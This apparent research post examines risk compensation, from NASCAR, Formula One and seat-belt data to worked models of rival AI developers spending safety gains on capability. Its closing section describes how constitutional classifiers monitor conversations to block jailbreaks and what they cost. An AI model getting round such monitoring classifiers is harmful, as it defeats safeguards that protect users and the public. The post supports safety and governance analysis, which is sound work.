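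The NASCAR study used data from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a blog post on the study. A 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so a change in who was racing probably doesn't fully explain the result.

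The implied offset is small. If 10% safer means a 10% lower chance of injury in each crash, and 2% more reckless driving means 2% more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset rate of about 0.2. Sobel and Nesbit concluded that total injuries fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), an item on a NASCAR news site.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used race-by-race data to study a later change. The data cover the introduction of the HANS device, a head and neck restraint, according to *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). Pope and Tollison found strong evidence that a major safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk for spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the device. The drivers themselves may well have been safer overall. In the five years after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001, accidents became more common, but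 injuries fell and nobody died in about 3,000 crashes, according to ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006).

Other factors could explain NASCAR's crash figures. After Earnhardt's death, NASCAR introduced cushioned track walls, compulsory head restraints and stricter rules on belts and seats, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one measure. ABC News' *The New NASCAR* also quotes plans to loosen regulation and put "the driving back in the driver's hands", which alone could increase crashes in later seasons. NASCAR also has a commercial reason to tolerate rough driving. *The demand for aggressive behavior in american stock car racing* (2011) reports that aggressive driving, with the accidents it often causes, is a very important influence on television audience size.

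The largest offset in racing comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset rate of about 1. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver. So a device that makes crashes survivable may lead drivers to compensate more than other safety improvements do.

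### Why slow adjustment is hard to measure

A researcher has to decide how long after a safety improvement to measure drivers' response. Suppose a new device cuts deaths by 10% at once, and riskier driving then cancels 6 percentage points of that over five years. Comparing the year before with the year after would show almost the whole 10% and suggest an offset rate near zero. Waiting five years would capture the response, but deaths may also change for other reasons in that time. If better roads and hospitals cut deaths by 2% a year, they would cut them by almost 10% over the five years, which is more than the 6-point response the researcher is trying to find.

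The answer can also depend on what the researcher counts. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, and people seem to have taken more care at first. Building Speed reports that car insurance claims were 40% lower for six weeks and then returned to normal, while deaths took two years to return to their old level.

Before NASCAR introduced a safer design called the Car of Tomorrow, Nesbit expected drivers to have some crashes because they were still learning to handle it. He also expected the crash rate to settle above its old level once they had learned. A study of the first season alone couldn't separate these two effects.

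Some of the response may take even longer. Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in NASCAR's top series in 2015, out of more than 43, who had raced when drivers were still dying on the track. The post suggests that the memory of those deaths disappears as drivers retire. A few seasons of data wouldn't show that effect, and the post doesn't test whether the newer drivers crash more.

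The seat-belt studies provide the best evidence on timing. Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among people in cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9% lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually become more careless, the benefit should have shrunk. Drivers could still have become somewhat more careless if belt use kept rising at the same time, but not enough to undo the gain.

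### Does distance from the ceiling explain the differences?

Racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers, and in *Notes on risk compensation* Trammell suspects this is because they are further from the performance ceiling. A NASCAR driver who goes slightly faster often has a much better chance of winning, while flying a plane as recklessly as possible would save passengers a few minutes and a little money. If the pattern is real, he would expect people to compensate least in flying, but he hasn't tested this.

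The measurements don't clearly show the pattern. NASCAR's offset rate of about 0.2 is well within the range that the seat-belt data allow for ordinary drivers, and far below Peltzman's figure of about 1. Because so many conditions stay the same in NASCAR, it provides clearer evidence that drivers compensate, but not that they compensate a lot. Formula One fits the explanation better, but distance from the ceiling would have to explain why the offset rate is 1 there and 0.2 in NASCAR, when speed wins races in both. For airlines, Trammell relies on the long fall in crashes per flight, which shows that safety work reduced crashes but not how much of the benefit pilots and airlines offset.

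The value of speed is not the only difference between racing and commuting. Racing probably attracts people who enjoy risk, and each place a driver gains is one that another driver loses. A better test would follow the same drivers as the reward for winning changed. Building Speed suggests that NASCAR's playoff format already pushes drivers towards riskier behaviour, but does not measure the effect.

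### From many drivers to a few companies

Evidence from cars is more useful for showing that people can compensate than for predicting how much AI developers will. About 40,000 people a year died on American roads in the period Cohen and Einav studied, yet their data are still consistent with both no compensation and an offset rate of about one half. No such record can exist for a catastrophe that happens at most once, so researchers would have to study what developers build, release or hold back, and estimate the risk separately.

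AI developers would lack the information that racing drivers have, since drivers see crashes often and can learn how much a new restraint protects them. A company deciding whether a safety technique justifies a more powerful system has to rely on tests and judgement, because it can't observe how often such systems end in catastrophe. It may overrate the technique and take on more extra risk than the technique removes, or underrate it and offset less of the safety gain than a well-informed driver would.

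The seat-belt studies count deaths per mile, so if safer cars lead people to drive further, the deaths on those extra miles aren't counted against the safety benefit. Measuring AI risk per system deployed leaves out the effect of wider use in the same way.

The people in these studies were already driving, so a modest offset among them is weak evidence of how a developer would respond if it would build nothing dangerous until better safety technology made it worthwhile.

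Averages are also less useful when there are only a few actors. If nine developers in ten don't change their behaviour and the tenth takes far more risk, the average response may look small while the chance of catastrophe rises. The other nine may then change their behaviour too, because a company may lose its market to a reckless rival, whereas a commuter can ignore a reckless driver two streets away.

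## What rivalry adds to the response

A developer with a rival has a reason to add performance even if performance has no value in itself, because the developer with the more capable system is more likely to win. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this motive in their 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the model and uses it to explain how a safety breakthrough can leave companies' systems as risky as before.

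### The frontier of safety and performance

The model starts with a frontier, a curve that shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer can move along this curve to get a more capable system by accepting more risk.

Trammell's survival formula, e^(−C/S), gives a frontier of this kind. With S = 2, a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe at a performance of 0.2, 61% at 1, and 37% at 2. A breakthrough that doubles S allows twice the performance at each safety level. A developer with a performance of 1 can then stay at 1 and raise its chance of avoiding catastrophe to 78%, or move to 2 and keep its chance at 61%.

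Competition pushes a developer to respond to a safety breakthrough by raising performance. Before the breakthrough, the developer had raised performance to the point where the added danger of any further increase would cancel out the benefit of better odds of winning. The breakthrough makes a further increase less dangerous but just as useful for winning, so the developer raises performance again. Its rival does the same, and neither ends up more likely to win than before.

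According to Modeling Cooperation, this competition can completely erode the benefit of a safety breakthrough. In some scenarios a safety improvement even increases risk, though this requires special assumptions. When companies are already at the performance ceiling, safety improvements always reduce risk.

### Two developers and a fixed prize

An invented example, much simpler than the published model, can reproduce all three results. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Either can cause a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and the probability that neither does so is e^(−(C1+C2)/S). If they survive, the first developer wins with probability C1/(C1+C2), the same contest function that Jensen and colleagues use. Its expected payoff is

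e^(−(C1+C2)/S) × C1/(C1+C2)

Each unit of performance the first developer adds shrinks the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S, as it did for a single developer. It also increases the chance of winning, by the proportion 1/C1 − 1/(C1+C2). If both developers have the same performance C, that comes to 1/(2C). Neither wants to change its performance when the two effects are equal:

1/(2C) = 1/S, so C = S/2

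The two performance levels then add up to S. The probability of survival is therefore e^(−1), or about 37%, however good the safety technology is, which means the offset rate is 1.

If performance has a ceiling of 1, the developers reach it when S = 2, where survival is still 37%. At S = 4, each would choose a performance of 2 but is limited to 1, and survival rises to 61%.

A graph in the web app has the same shape. As high performance becomes easier to make safe, total safety stays flat at first and starts to rise only when companies hit the ceiling. The size of a breakthrough therefore matters. In the example, raising S from 1 to 2 leaves the risk unchanged, while raising it from 1 to 4 reduces the risk from 63% to 39%. The risk would have fallen to 22% if both developers had kept their performance at 0.5, so the offset rate for the larger breakthrough is 0.42.

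Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care about safety and so already operate at the ceiling. The reader who objected to Trammell's argument reached much the same conclusion.

Safer systems may also lead researchers to develop new technologies that raise the ceiling, which the model leaves out. In that case Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation, but probably less than when companies are far below the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example rises from 1 to 1.5 as S goes from 2 to 4, survival improves only to 47%, instead of 61% with a fixed ceiling, an offset rate of 0.56. If the ceiling doubles along with S, the whole gain disappears.

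### What the two would choose together

Suppose the two developers chose their performance together and split the expected winnings. The prize is worth 1 whoever wins it, so higher performance would only add danger. They would both choose zero, survival would be 100%, and each would expect 0.5, compared with 0.18 as rivals below the ceiling. Rivalry therefore accounts for all the risk and all the compensation in this example.

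Each developer harms the other in two ways when it raises its performance. Suppose both have a performance of 1 at S = 2, and one raises its performance to 1.1. Its own expected payoff hardly changes, because its better odds of winning offset the extra danger. Its rival's expected payoff falls by 9%, about half from worse odds of winning and half from the extra danger. Gan also separates the effect of the contest from the effect of shared danger.

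*Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series on modelling AI governance, gives a simpler case in which two developers each choose between a safe and a risky action. The risky action triples a developer's payoff but adds a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it, even though both would be better off if neither did.

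The same page works through a model in which developers compete in a ratio contest and pay for both safety and performance. When performance becomes cheaper, they produce more of it but no more safety. A developer that spent its savings on safety would protect its rival as much as itself and would fall behind in the contest. When safety becomes cheaper, both safety and performance rise. This is more encouraging than the two-developer example, but this version of the model assumes that performance doesn't make safety harder to achieve, so the extra performance does no damage.

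Assuming a fixed prize probably exaggerates what rivalry adds, because more capable AI is usually worth something to its developer even apart from winning the contest. Suppose instead that the winner gets 1 plus the combined performance of both developers, with no ceiling. If the two choose together, they face the same choice as Trammell's single developer with k = 1.

| Safety technology | Survival, choosing together | Survival, choosing as rivals |
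|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 100% | 20% |
| S = 2 | 61% | 17% |
| S = 4 | 47% | 15% |

Rivalry now makes the world much more dangerous at every level of safety technology, but better technology does less harm with rivalry than without it. Between S = 2 and S = 4, the offset rate is 1.8 if the developers choose together and about 1.1 if they are rivals. Like Trammell's developer, the cooperating pair loses the restraint that poor technology had imposed, while the rivals showed little restraint even when the technology was poor.

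Modeling Cooperation notes that competition often makes compensation worse. In the table, rivalry raises the risk in both versions of the example, but its effect on the share of a safety gain that developers offset differs. Rivalry increases that share when the prize is fixed and reduces it when performance is valuable in its own right.

In the table's first row, the rivals would also be better off if neither had built anything, since their combined expected payoff would be 1 instead of 0.52. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds something similar in a model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

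Safety also depends on how much a developer minds losing. In the fixed-prize example, a developer that loses gets nothing, so a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a catastrophe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call the loss from a rival's victory "enmity". If each developer instead values the other's safe victory at half the prize, each chooses a performance of S/6 and survival is 72%. Better safety technology still makes no difference until they reach the ceiling, which now happens at S = 6 instead of S = 2. Less hostile rivals are safer to begin with, but they need a bigger improvement in safety technology to become safer still. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar effect of enmity in a race between states.

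### How better safety can raise the risk

The example has so far used a ratio contest, in which doubling your performance has the same effect on your odds whether you start at 0.01 or at 0.5. Another common contest function depends on the difference in performance. In its logit form, the first developer wins with probability

e^(m×C1) ÷ (e^(m×C1) + e^(m×C2))

where m measures how sensitive the contest is to a lead. With m = 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning and a lead of 1 gives 88%.

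Consider again the case of a fixed prize and a performance ceiling of 1. When the developers have equal performance, a small increase raises a developer's chance of winning at a proportional rate of m/2 per unit and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S per unit. Neither rate depends on how much performance the developers already have. If S is below 2/m, the danger therefore outweighs the advantage at every performance level, and both developers stay at zero. If S is above 2/m, the reverse holds and both go straight to the ceiling.

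With m = 2, the switch comes at S = 1.

| Safety technology | Ratio contest | Logit contest, m = 2 | Choosing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.5 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| S = 1.1 | 37% | 16% | 100% |
| S = 2 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| S = 4 | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| S = 20 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

In the logit contest, better safety technology first raises the risk and then lowers it, as it did with a single developer. But Trammell's single developer always gained from better technology, even when it took more risk as a result. Here, the improvement can leave both rivals worse off. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5 when safety technology is too poor to use, and only 0.08 once S reaches 1.1.

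The value of m determines where the switch comes and how low survival falls. Just above the switch, survival is e^(−m). If m = 0.5, the developers hold back until S = 4, and survival then drops to 61%. If m = 5, they go to the ceiling as soon as S passes 0.4, and survival drops below 1%. In a highly sensitive contest, developers race even when safety technology is very poor, so almost any later improvement makes them safer. A less sensitive contest is safer to start with, but an improvement can backfire over a wider range of S.

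Modeling Cooperation warns against overstating the backfire result. The result holds only if the safety improvement scales to all levels of performance and the contest function has a particular form. The group calls both assumptions quite restrictive and considers the result plausible in the model but "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The example supports the first half of this warning. In the logit contest with m = 2 and S = 0.8, both developers start at zero performance. If a technique doubles S at every level of performance, they move to the ceiling and survival falls to 29%. If it works only up to a performance of 0.2, they move only to 0.2 and survival falls to 78%. This still adds risk, but mainly because the example starts with no risk.

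The warning about the contest function is harder to accept without qualification, because the logit contest isn't the only one that produces a backfire. Suppose each developer enters a ratio contest with existing strengths, such as loyal customers and a safe product, that count as much as 0.5 units of performance but carry no danger. A developer's chance of winning is then its performance plus 0.5, divided by the total of that sum for both developers. Each chooses a performance of S/2 − 0.5, as long as this lies between zero and the ceiling of 1. Survival falls gradually, with no sudden drop, from 100% at S = 1 to 61% at S = 2 and 51% at S = 3, then recovers to 61% at S = 4.

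### Which contest function suits AI

Two of the five researchers who developed the safety-performance tradeoff model later used the logit form. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology, where each state must give up some performance to gain safety. One reason they give is that research depends partly on luck, so a less capable team should still have some chance of succeeding first. Their second reason is that the size of the gap between rivals should matter, because scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme said that fear of a rival catching up had led them to favour performance over safety.

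The second reason is not decisive, because a larger gap also improves the leader's odds in a ratio contest. The two functions differ most when both developers are very cautious. If one has a performance of 0.01 and the other moves to 0.02, a ratio contest gives the second developer a two-thirds chance of winning with almost no extra danger, while the logit contest with m = 2 gives it 50.5%. In a pure ratio contest, complete restraint can never last, because even the smallest step above zero is certain to beat a rival at zero.

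That seems too extreme for AI companies. They already have customers, computing power and products that carry no risk of catastrophe, and a barely more dangerous system wouldn't make all of that irrelevant. A contest in which the first small increases in danger bring little advantage is therefore more plausible, at least when risk is near zero. Better safety technology can raise risk in that kind of contest.

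But the choice between a ratio and a difference depends on how performance is measured. If you replace each developer's performance with its logarithm, the ratio contest becomes a logit contest with m = 1. The question of which formula is right therefore only makes sense once the scale is fixed. The response to safety technology depends on how much extra danger a developer must accept to improve its odds by a given amount, and on whether that extra danger grows or shrinks as performance rises.

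*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that rational developers will be highly reckless if a technology could "blow up" but gives the most reckless developer a very effective advantage. This holds even if they care much less about winning than about avoiding destruction.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, developing the technology may depend on searching through many ideas, and luck matters a lot. When m is high, it is clear how research capability leads to success. Decisiveness is more likely to be high if the new technology is a further version of an existing one. As m grows without limit, the state with the highest performance becomes certain to win.

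They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If states don't know each other's capabilities, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, the proof shows only that risk is higher when decisiveness is very high than when it is close to zero. The invented example fits this pattern. At S = 0.5, both developers stay at zero if m = 2 but go to the ceiling if m = 5.

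The main historical illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take. The United States then put far more money into the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test despite physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which gave it other reasons to hurry.

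Experiments offer some support for the underlying motive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in earlier contest experiments often took more risk when the contest was closer to winner-take-all, when risk-taking improved their relative performance, or when they were unlikely to win.

An AI race that mostly scales up known methods would be more decisive than one that depends on a new idea, by the criteria of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The value of a lead also depends on the prize. If several companies can sell competing systems, a small lead may win only a few more customers, but a lead that brings a lasting military or economic advantage could be worth almost the entire prize. Developers respond to their beliefs about the race, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress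 can create unnecessary risk by making corner-cutting seem more likely to benefit developers.

The contest function also affects the level of risk when better safety technology makes no difference. If the ratio contest uses the square of each developer's performance, survival drops from 37% to 14%, and again stays constant as S improves until the developers reach the ceiling. So a developer's sensitivity to small leads can have a large effect on the level of risk and very little effect on the offset rate.

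### Safety techniques with limited reach

Modeling Cooperation lists other ways safety research can reduce risk in the model, including finding techniques that don't scale with performance. The performance level beyond which such a technique stops helping can act as a shared ceiling for rivals. In the ratio contest with a fixed prize and no ceiling, both developers have a performance of 1 at S = 2, and survival is 37%. If a new technique doubles S at every performance level, both move to a performance of 2 and survival stays at 37%. If it doubles S only up to a performance of 1, neither gains by going further alone, so both stay at 1 and survival rises to 61%.

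Another option is to improve only the leader's safety. Whether this works in the invented example depends on whose system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose one developer raises its S from 2 to 8 with a technique it doesn't share. That developer increases its performance from 1 to 2.67 and becomes the leader, while its rival takes more risk to keep up and increases its performance from 1 to 1.33. If either system can cause a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 37%, as before, because the rival's added danger cancels the leader's improvement.

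If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the developers make the same choices but survival rises from 61% to 65%. The leader is now the safer developer and wins two times out of three. Sharing the technique with the laggard would bring survival back to 61%, since both would race on equal terms again.

Sharing can be the better policy once the leader has reached the performance ceiling. Modeling Cooperation reports that improving the laggard's safety can then reduce risk. Suppose either system can cause a catastrophe, the ceiling is 1, and the leader is at the ceiling with S = 4. If the laggard's S rises from 1 to 2, the laggard increases its performance from 0.62 to 1. Survival rises from 42% to 47%, though it would have reached 57% if the laggard's performance had stayed at 0.62. The leader can't respond by speeding up, and the laggard gains less from each further step as it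 catches up, so the laggard uses only part of the improvement for performance.

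## Cheaper, more effective and performance-enhancing safety

The examples so far have put all progress in safety technology into one number, S. Actual advances differ in what they offer a developer:

- Cheaper safety gives the same protection for fewer resources.
- More effective safety gives more protection for the same resources.
- Performance-enhancing safety gives protection and also makes the product better.

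Making safety cheaper and making it more effective are often the same advance described in two ways. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's odds of not causing a catastrophe are s = A × X^α ÷ C^θ, where X is the compute (computing power) it uses for safety and A is the productivity of that compute. If α is 0.5, a technique that doubles A doubles the odds at any given level of spending, or lets the developer keep its old odds with a quarter of the compute. A technique that made safety four times cheaper would change the formula in the same way, so a developer should respond to both alike.

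This equivalence fails if a technique works at only one level of spending. For example, spending more on a filter that blocks dangerous requests may not make it any stronger. A cheaper filter then frees compute without adding safety, while a more effective one adds safety for the same amount of compute.

### Where 15 freed units of compute go

Consider a developer with 100 units of compute, which uses 20 for safety and 80 for performance. Jensen and colleagues give performance a formula of its own:

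C = B × Y^β

Here Y is the compute used for performance, B is its productivity, and β determines how quickly performance improves as Y increases. Suppose α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, and the developer starts with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. Safety research then lets the developer maintain its present protection with 5 units instead of 20.

| Use of the 15 freed units | Safety compute | Performance compute | Performance (start = 100) | Risk |
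|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10% |
| Left idle | 5 | 80 | 100 | 10% |
| All to safety | 20 | 80 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All to performance | 5 | 95 | 109 | 10.8% |
| Split as rivals would split them | 13.3 | 86.7 | 104 | 6.6% |

If all 15 units go to performance, the risk is slightly higher than before, because a more capable system is harder to make safe. Keeping the risk at 10% while using all remaining compute for performance would take 5.9 units of safety compute instead of 5.

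The last row assumes two identical developers in a ratio contest, where either can cause a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each moves compute between safety and performance until the last unit is worth the same in both uses:

0.5 ÷ ((1 + s) × X) = (0.25 − 0.5 ÷ (1 + s)) ÷ Y

The left side is the proportional gain that another unit of safety compute brings to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. On the right, another unit of performance compute improves the chance of winning (the 0.25) but makes a catastrophe more likely. The equation simplifies to X/Y = 2/(s − 1). At the starting odds of s = 9, X must be a quarter of Y, which matches the original split of 20 and 80. After the advance, 8.3 of the 15 freed units go back to safety and 6.7 go to performance. The offset rate is 0.29.

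The offset rate here is much lower than the rate of 1 in the earlier ratio contest, where only danger held the rivals back. Here they are held back mainly by a shortage of compute. At the start, 1% more performance would raise a developer's chance of winning by 0.5% and lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.1%. Each developer would choose more performance if compute were free, so scarce compute works like a soft ceiling on performance.

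The single-strength filter, by contrast, can't provide more protection when it gets cheaper. If its cost falls from 20 to 5, rivals put the freed 15 units into performance, and the risk rises from 10% to 10.8%. If it still costs 20 but doubles the odds of a safe outcome, the risk falls to 5.3%, as long as the developers keep using it. The cheaper filter raises risk only because safety and performance draw on the same compute. If the safety budget came from a grant that the developer couldn't spend on anything else, the risk would stay at 10%.

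Lowering the cost of a safety technique can still reduce risk if more developers then use it. Suppose a filter would cut a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 7% at any level of performance. If the filter cost 20 units, it would lower the developer's chance of winning against a rival without the filter from 50% to 47.2%, a proportional loss of 5.6%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 90% to 93%, a proportional gain of only 3.3%, so the developer wouldn't use the filter. If it cost 5 units, the loss would be 1.3% and the filter would be worth using.

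Freed compute can also go to customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Serving more customers counts as higher performance too, even if the system stays the same.

### How fast safety gets harder

In the budget above, the exponent θ was 1, so doubling performance would halve the odds of avoiding catastrophe if safety spending stayed the same. If θ were 2, doubling performance would cut those odds to a quarter. A θ of zero means performance has no effect on safety, and a negative θ means better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues think θ may be low or negative when a system has to be safe to perform well in the market. Their example is autonomous cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

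Putting the two formulas together gives

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X^α ÷ Y^(θβ)

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when θ is 0.5, stay the same when θ is 1, and fall by 29% when θ is 2. Many experiments show that the performance of neural networks grows as a power law with compute, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows.

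In the model, cheaper compute makes a catastrophe less likely for identical developers if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Developers buy more compute for both safety and performance when the price falls, so the result depends on which of the two grows faster.

In the equilibrium for two developers that each start with a 10% risk and would lose only the prize in a catastrophe, cheaper compute has a different effect from better safety technology. The percentages are the overall risk from both developers, which starts at 19%.

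| θ | Price of compute halves | Safety productivity A doubles | Offset rate when A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.1% | 12.4% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 19.0% | 12.8% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 14.1% | 0.44 |

Cheaper compute can raise or lower risk, but better safety technology lowers it in every row. Developers offset more of the gain when θ is high. A cut in the cost of safety alone is therefore much better for safety than a general fall in the price of compute, even though both free up a developer's resources.

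Jensen and colleagues computed their results with a program that starts with a guess at each developer's spending, finds each one's best response to the other, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They tested each claim on a finite set of parameter values and describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The result about prices applies only when every developer pays the same price, since a large enough subsidy to one developer can make that developer safer by freeing it from competition.

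*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, says price changes alone are not an especially promising way to improve safety. It predicts much better results from discounts that depend on conduct, such as passing a safety audit.

A technique can also lower θ, so that it helps more capable systems the most. Whether this is good depends on what is holding developers back. Suppose that performance costs nothing, so that only danger restrains two rivals in a ratio contest. With equal rivals, the gain in the chance of winning then matches the loss in the chance of avoiding catastrophe at

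0.5 = θ ÷ (1 + s), so s = 2θ − 1

The productivity A has dropped out, so raising it doesn't change the risk, as in the earlier ratio contest, but lowering θ increases the risk. Suppose A × X^α is fixed at 12. With θ = 2, each developer chooses a performance of 2 and has a 25% risk of causing a catastrophe. If a technique cuts θ to 1, each developer raises its performance to 12, and its risk rises to 50%. If performance had stayed at 2, the risk would have fallen to 14%.

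The result is much milder with a 100-unit budget. If a technique doubles the odds at the starting performance and also cuts θ from 1 to 0.5, each developer ends up with a risk of 6.7%. This is almost the same as the 6.6% when A alone doubles, because neither developer has enough compute for a large jump in performance.

### Extra resources and the number of rivals

If the compute needed to meet a fixed safety target falls from 20 units to 5, a developer that only wants to keep meeting that target is in the same position as if it had been given 15 extra units. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study the effect of extra resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

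Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than a critical number, and raises that risk if there are more. UChicago Harris (2026), the school of two of the paper's authors, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms because they can spend more on safety alongside capability.

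That number is also the critical market size above which firms race despite a negative expected payoff, which may explain the reversal. Firms that expect to gain from AGI have a reason to use part of any new resources for safety, to protect that gain. Firms that expect to lose from it race only because the others do, and a catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out.

Adding firms while the industry's total resources stay the same also raises risk, because each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The same safety advance could therefore lower risk in a market with few firms and raise it in a market with many.

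AGI's earlier arrival matters even when there are few firms. Suppose extra resources raise the chance of AGI arriving within ten years from 50% to 60%, but lower the risk of catastrophe given arrival from 20% to 18%. The total risk over the ten years then rises from 10% to 10.8%.

Jensen and colleagues get a different condition because their model has no arrival date and lets developers buy as much compute as they want. The direction of the effect then depends on θ, α and β, and adding more identical developers doesn't change it. To predict what developers will do with freed compute, we would need to know both how fast safety gets harder and how many serious competitors there are.

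Dziuda concludes from her model that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

### Safety that sells

Arguments that competition reduces safety usually assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a model of two rival economies, which both cut alignment to the minimum they can get away with if alignment work slows capability growth. The assumption doesn't hold for performance-enhancing safety, so even a developer that doesn't care about catastrophe has a reason to adopt it.

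In the ratio contest, a technique that improves safety and also doubles B raises such a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 67% if its rival doesn't have it. The rival then has a strong incentive to adopt the technique too. Both developers have this incentive even if they think catastrophe is unlikely and nobody pays them to be careful.

But higher performance also increases the danger. With compute unchanged, the odds of avoiding catastrophe improve only if A grows by a larger factor than B^θ. If θ = 1, a technique that raises A by 50% and doubles B would cut a developer's risk from 10% to 6.9% at the old performance. With the same division of compute, however, performance doubles and the risk rises to 12.9%. The two rivals then move some compute back to safety, and the risk settles at 11.8%, an offset rate of 1.6. If θ were 0.25, doubling performance would reduce the odds of avoiding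 catastrophe by only 16%, and the technique would lower the risk.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the disputed case, because developers use it both to discourage harmful answers and to make a model more helpful. Defenders can argue that it made safer behaviour part of an ordinary commercial product, while critics can argue that a more useful product attracts customers and investment, in addition to the effect on release decisions that Trammell suggests. They can both be right, and under the formula the answer depends on whether human feedback raised A by more than B^θ.

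The evidence on this is thin. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022, in which helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways as they grew larger, as a possible example of safety keeping up with performance. But that research concerns the effect of model size and doesn't show how much human feedback itself added to either safety or performance. It also provides little evidence about catastrophe, since a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming safe in every other respect.

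Whether human feedback made AI development safer also depends heavily on what developers would have done without it. If another method would soon have made models just as useful, human feedback added little risk by improving performance, and its safety benefits still count. If human feedback brought commercial AI forward by years, the risk from the extra performance should be weighed against those benefits.

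Commercial demand also favours the kinds of safety that customers can notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident. But it argues that frontier AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice when an assistant keeps making mistakes, but they can't easily tell whether a reliable one has a small chance of causing a disaster.

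The strength of the commercial incentive also varies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which investments such as collecting more data reduce accidents, and finds that the form of competition strongly influences how much firms invest.

### What safety methods cost

Safety classifiers have become cheaper to run. These separate AI systems monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, including those that users try to get with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of requests in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the newer version adds only about 1% to compute, is more robust and refuses less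 often.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the savings in compute came from. They began with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to bypass than the first version but used about 50% more compute. They then had a small classifier screen every conversation and pass about one in ten to a larger one. This and other efficiency gains cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added simple detectors that read the model's internal signals, reusing calculations the model has already made. The complete system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the classifier they began with, and flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

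This is close to the worked budget. The first version of the classifiers used about 19% of the total compute for running the model and classifiers, and the new version uses about 1%, so the same hardware can handle about 22% more conversations. If a developer used all the savings that way and each conversation carried the same small risk, the total risk would also rise by about 22%. However, the new version is also more robust, which lowers the risk per conversation.

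A single advance can also be of more than one kind. The newer classifiers are both cheaper and more effective than the old ones, and they give customers a better product because the model refuses fewer harmless requests. But they still have a small cost compared with having no classifiers, so a developer that doesn't care about misuse would have no reason to add them.

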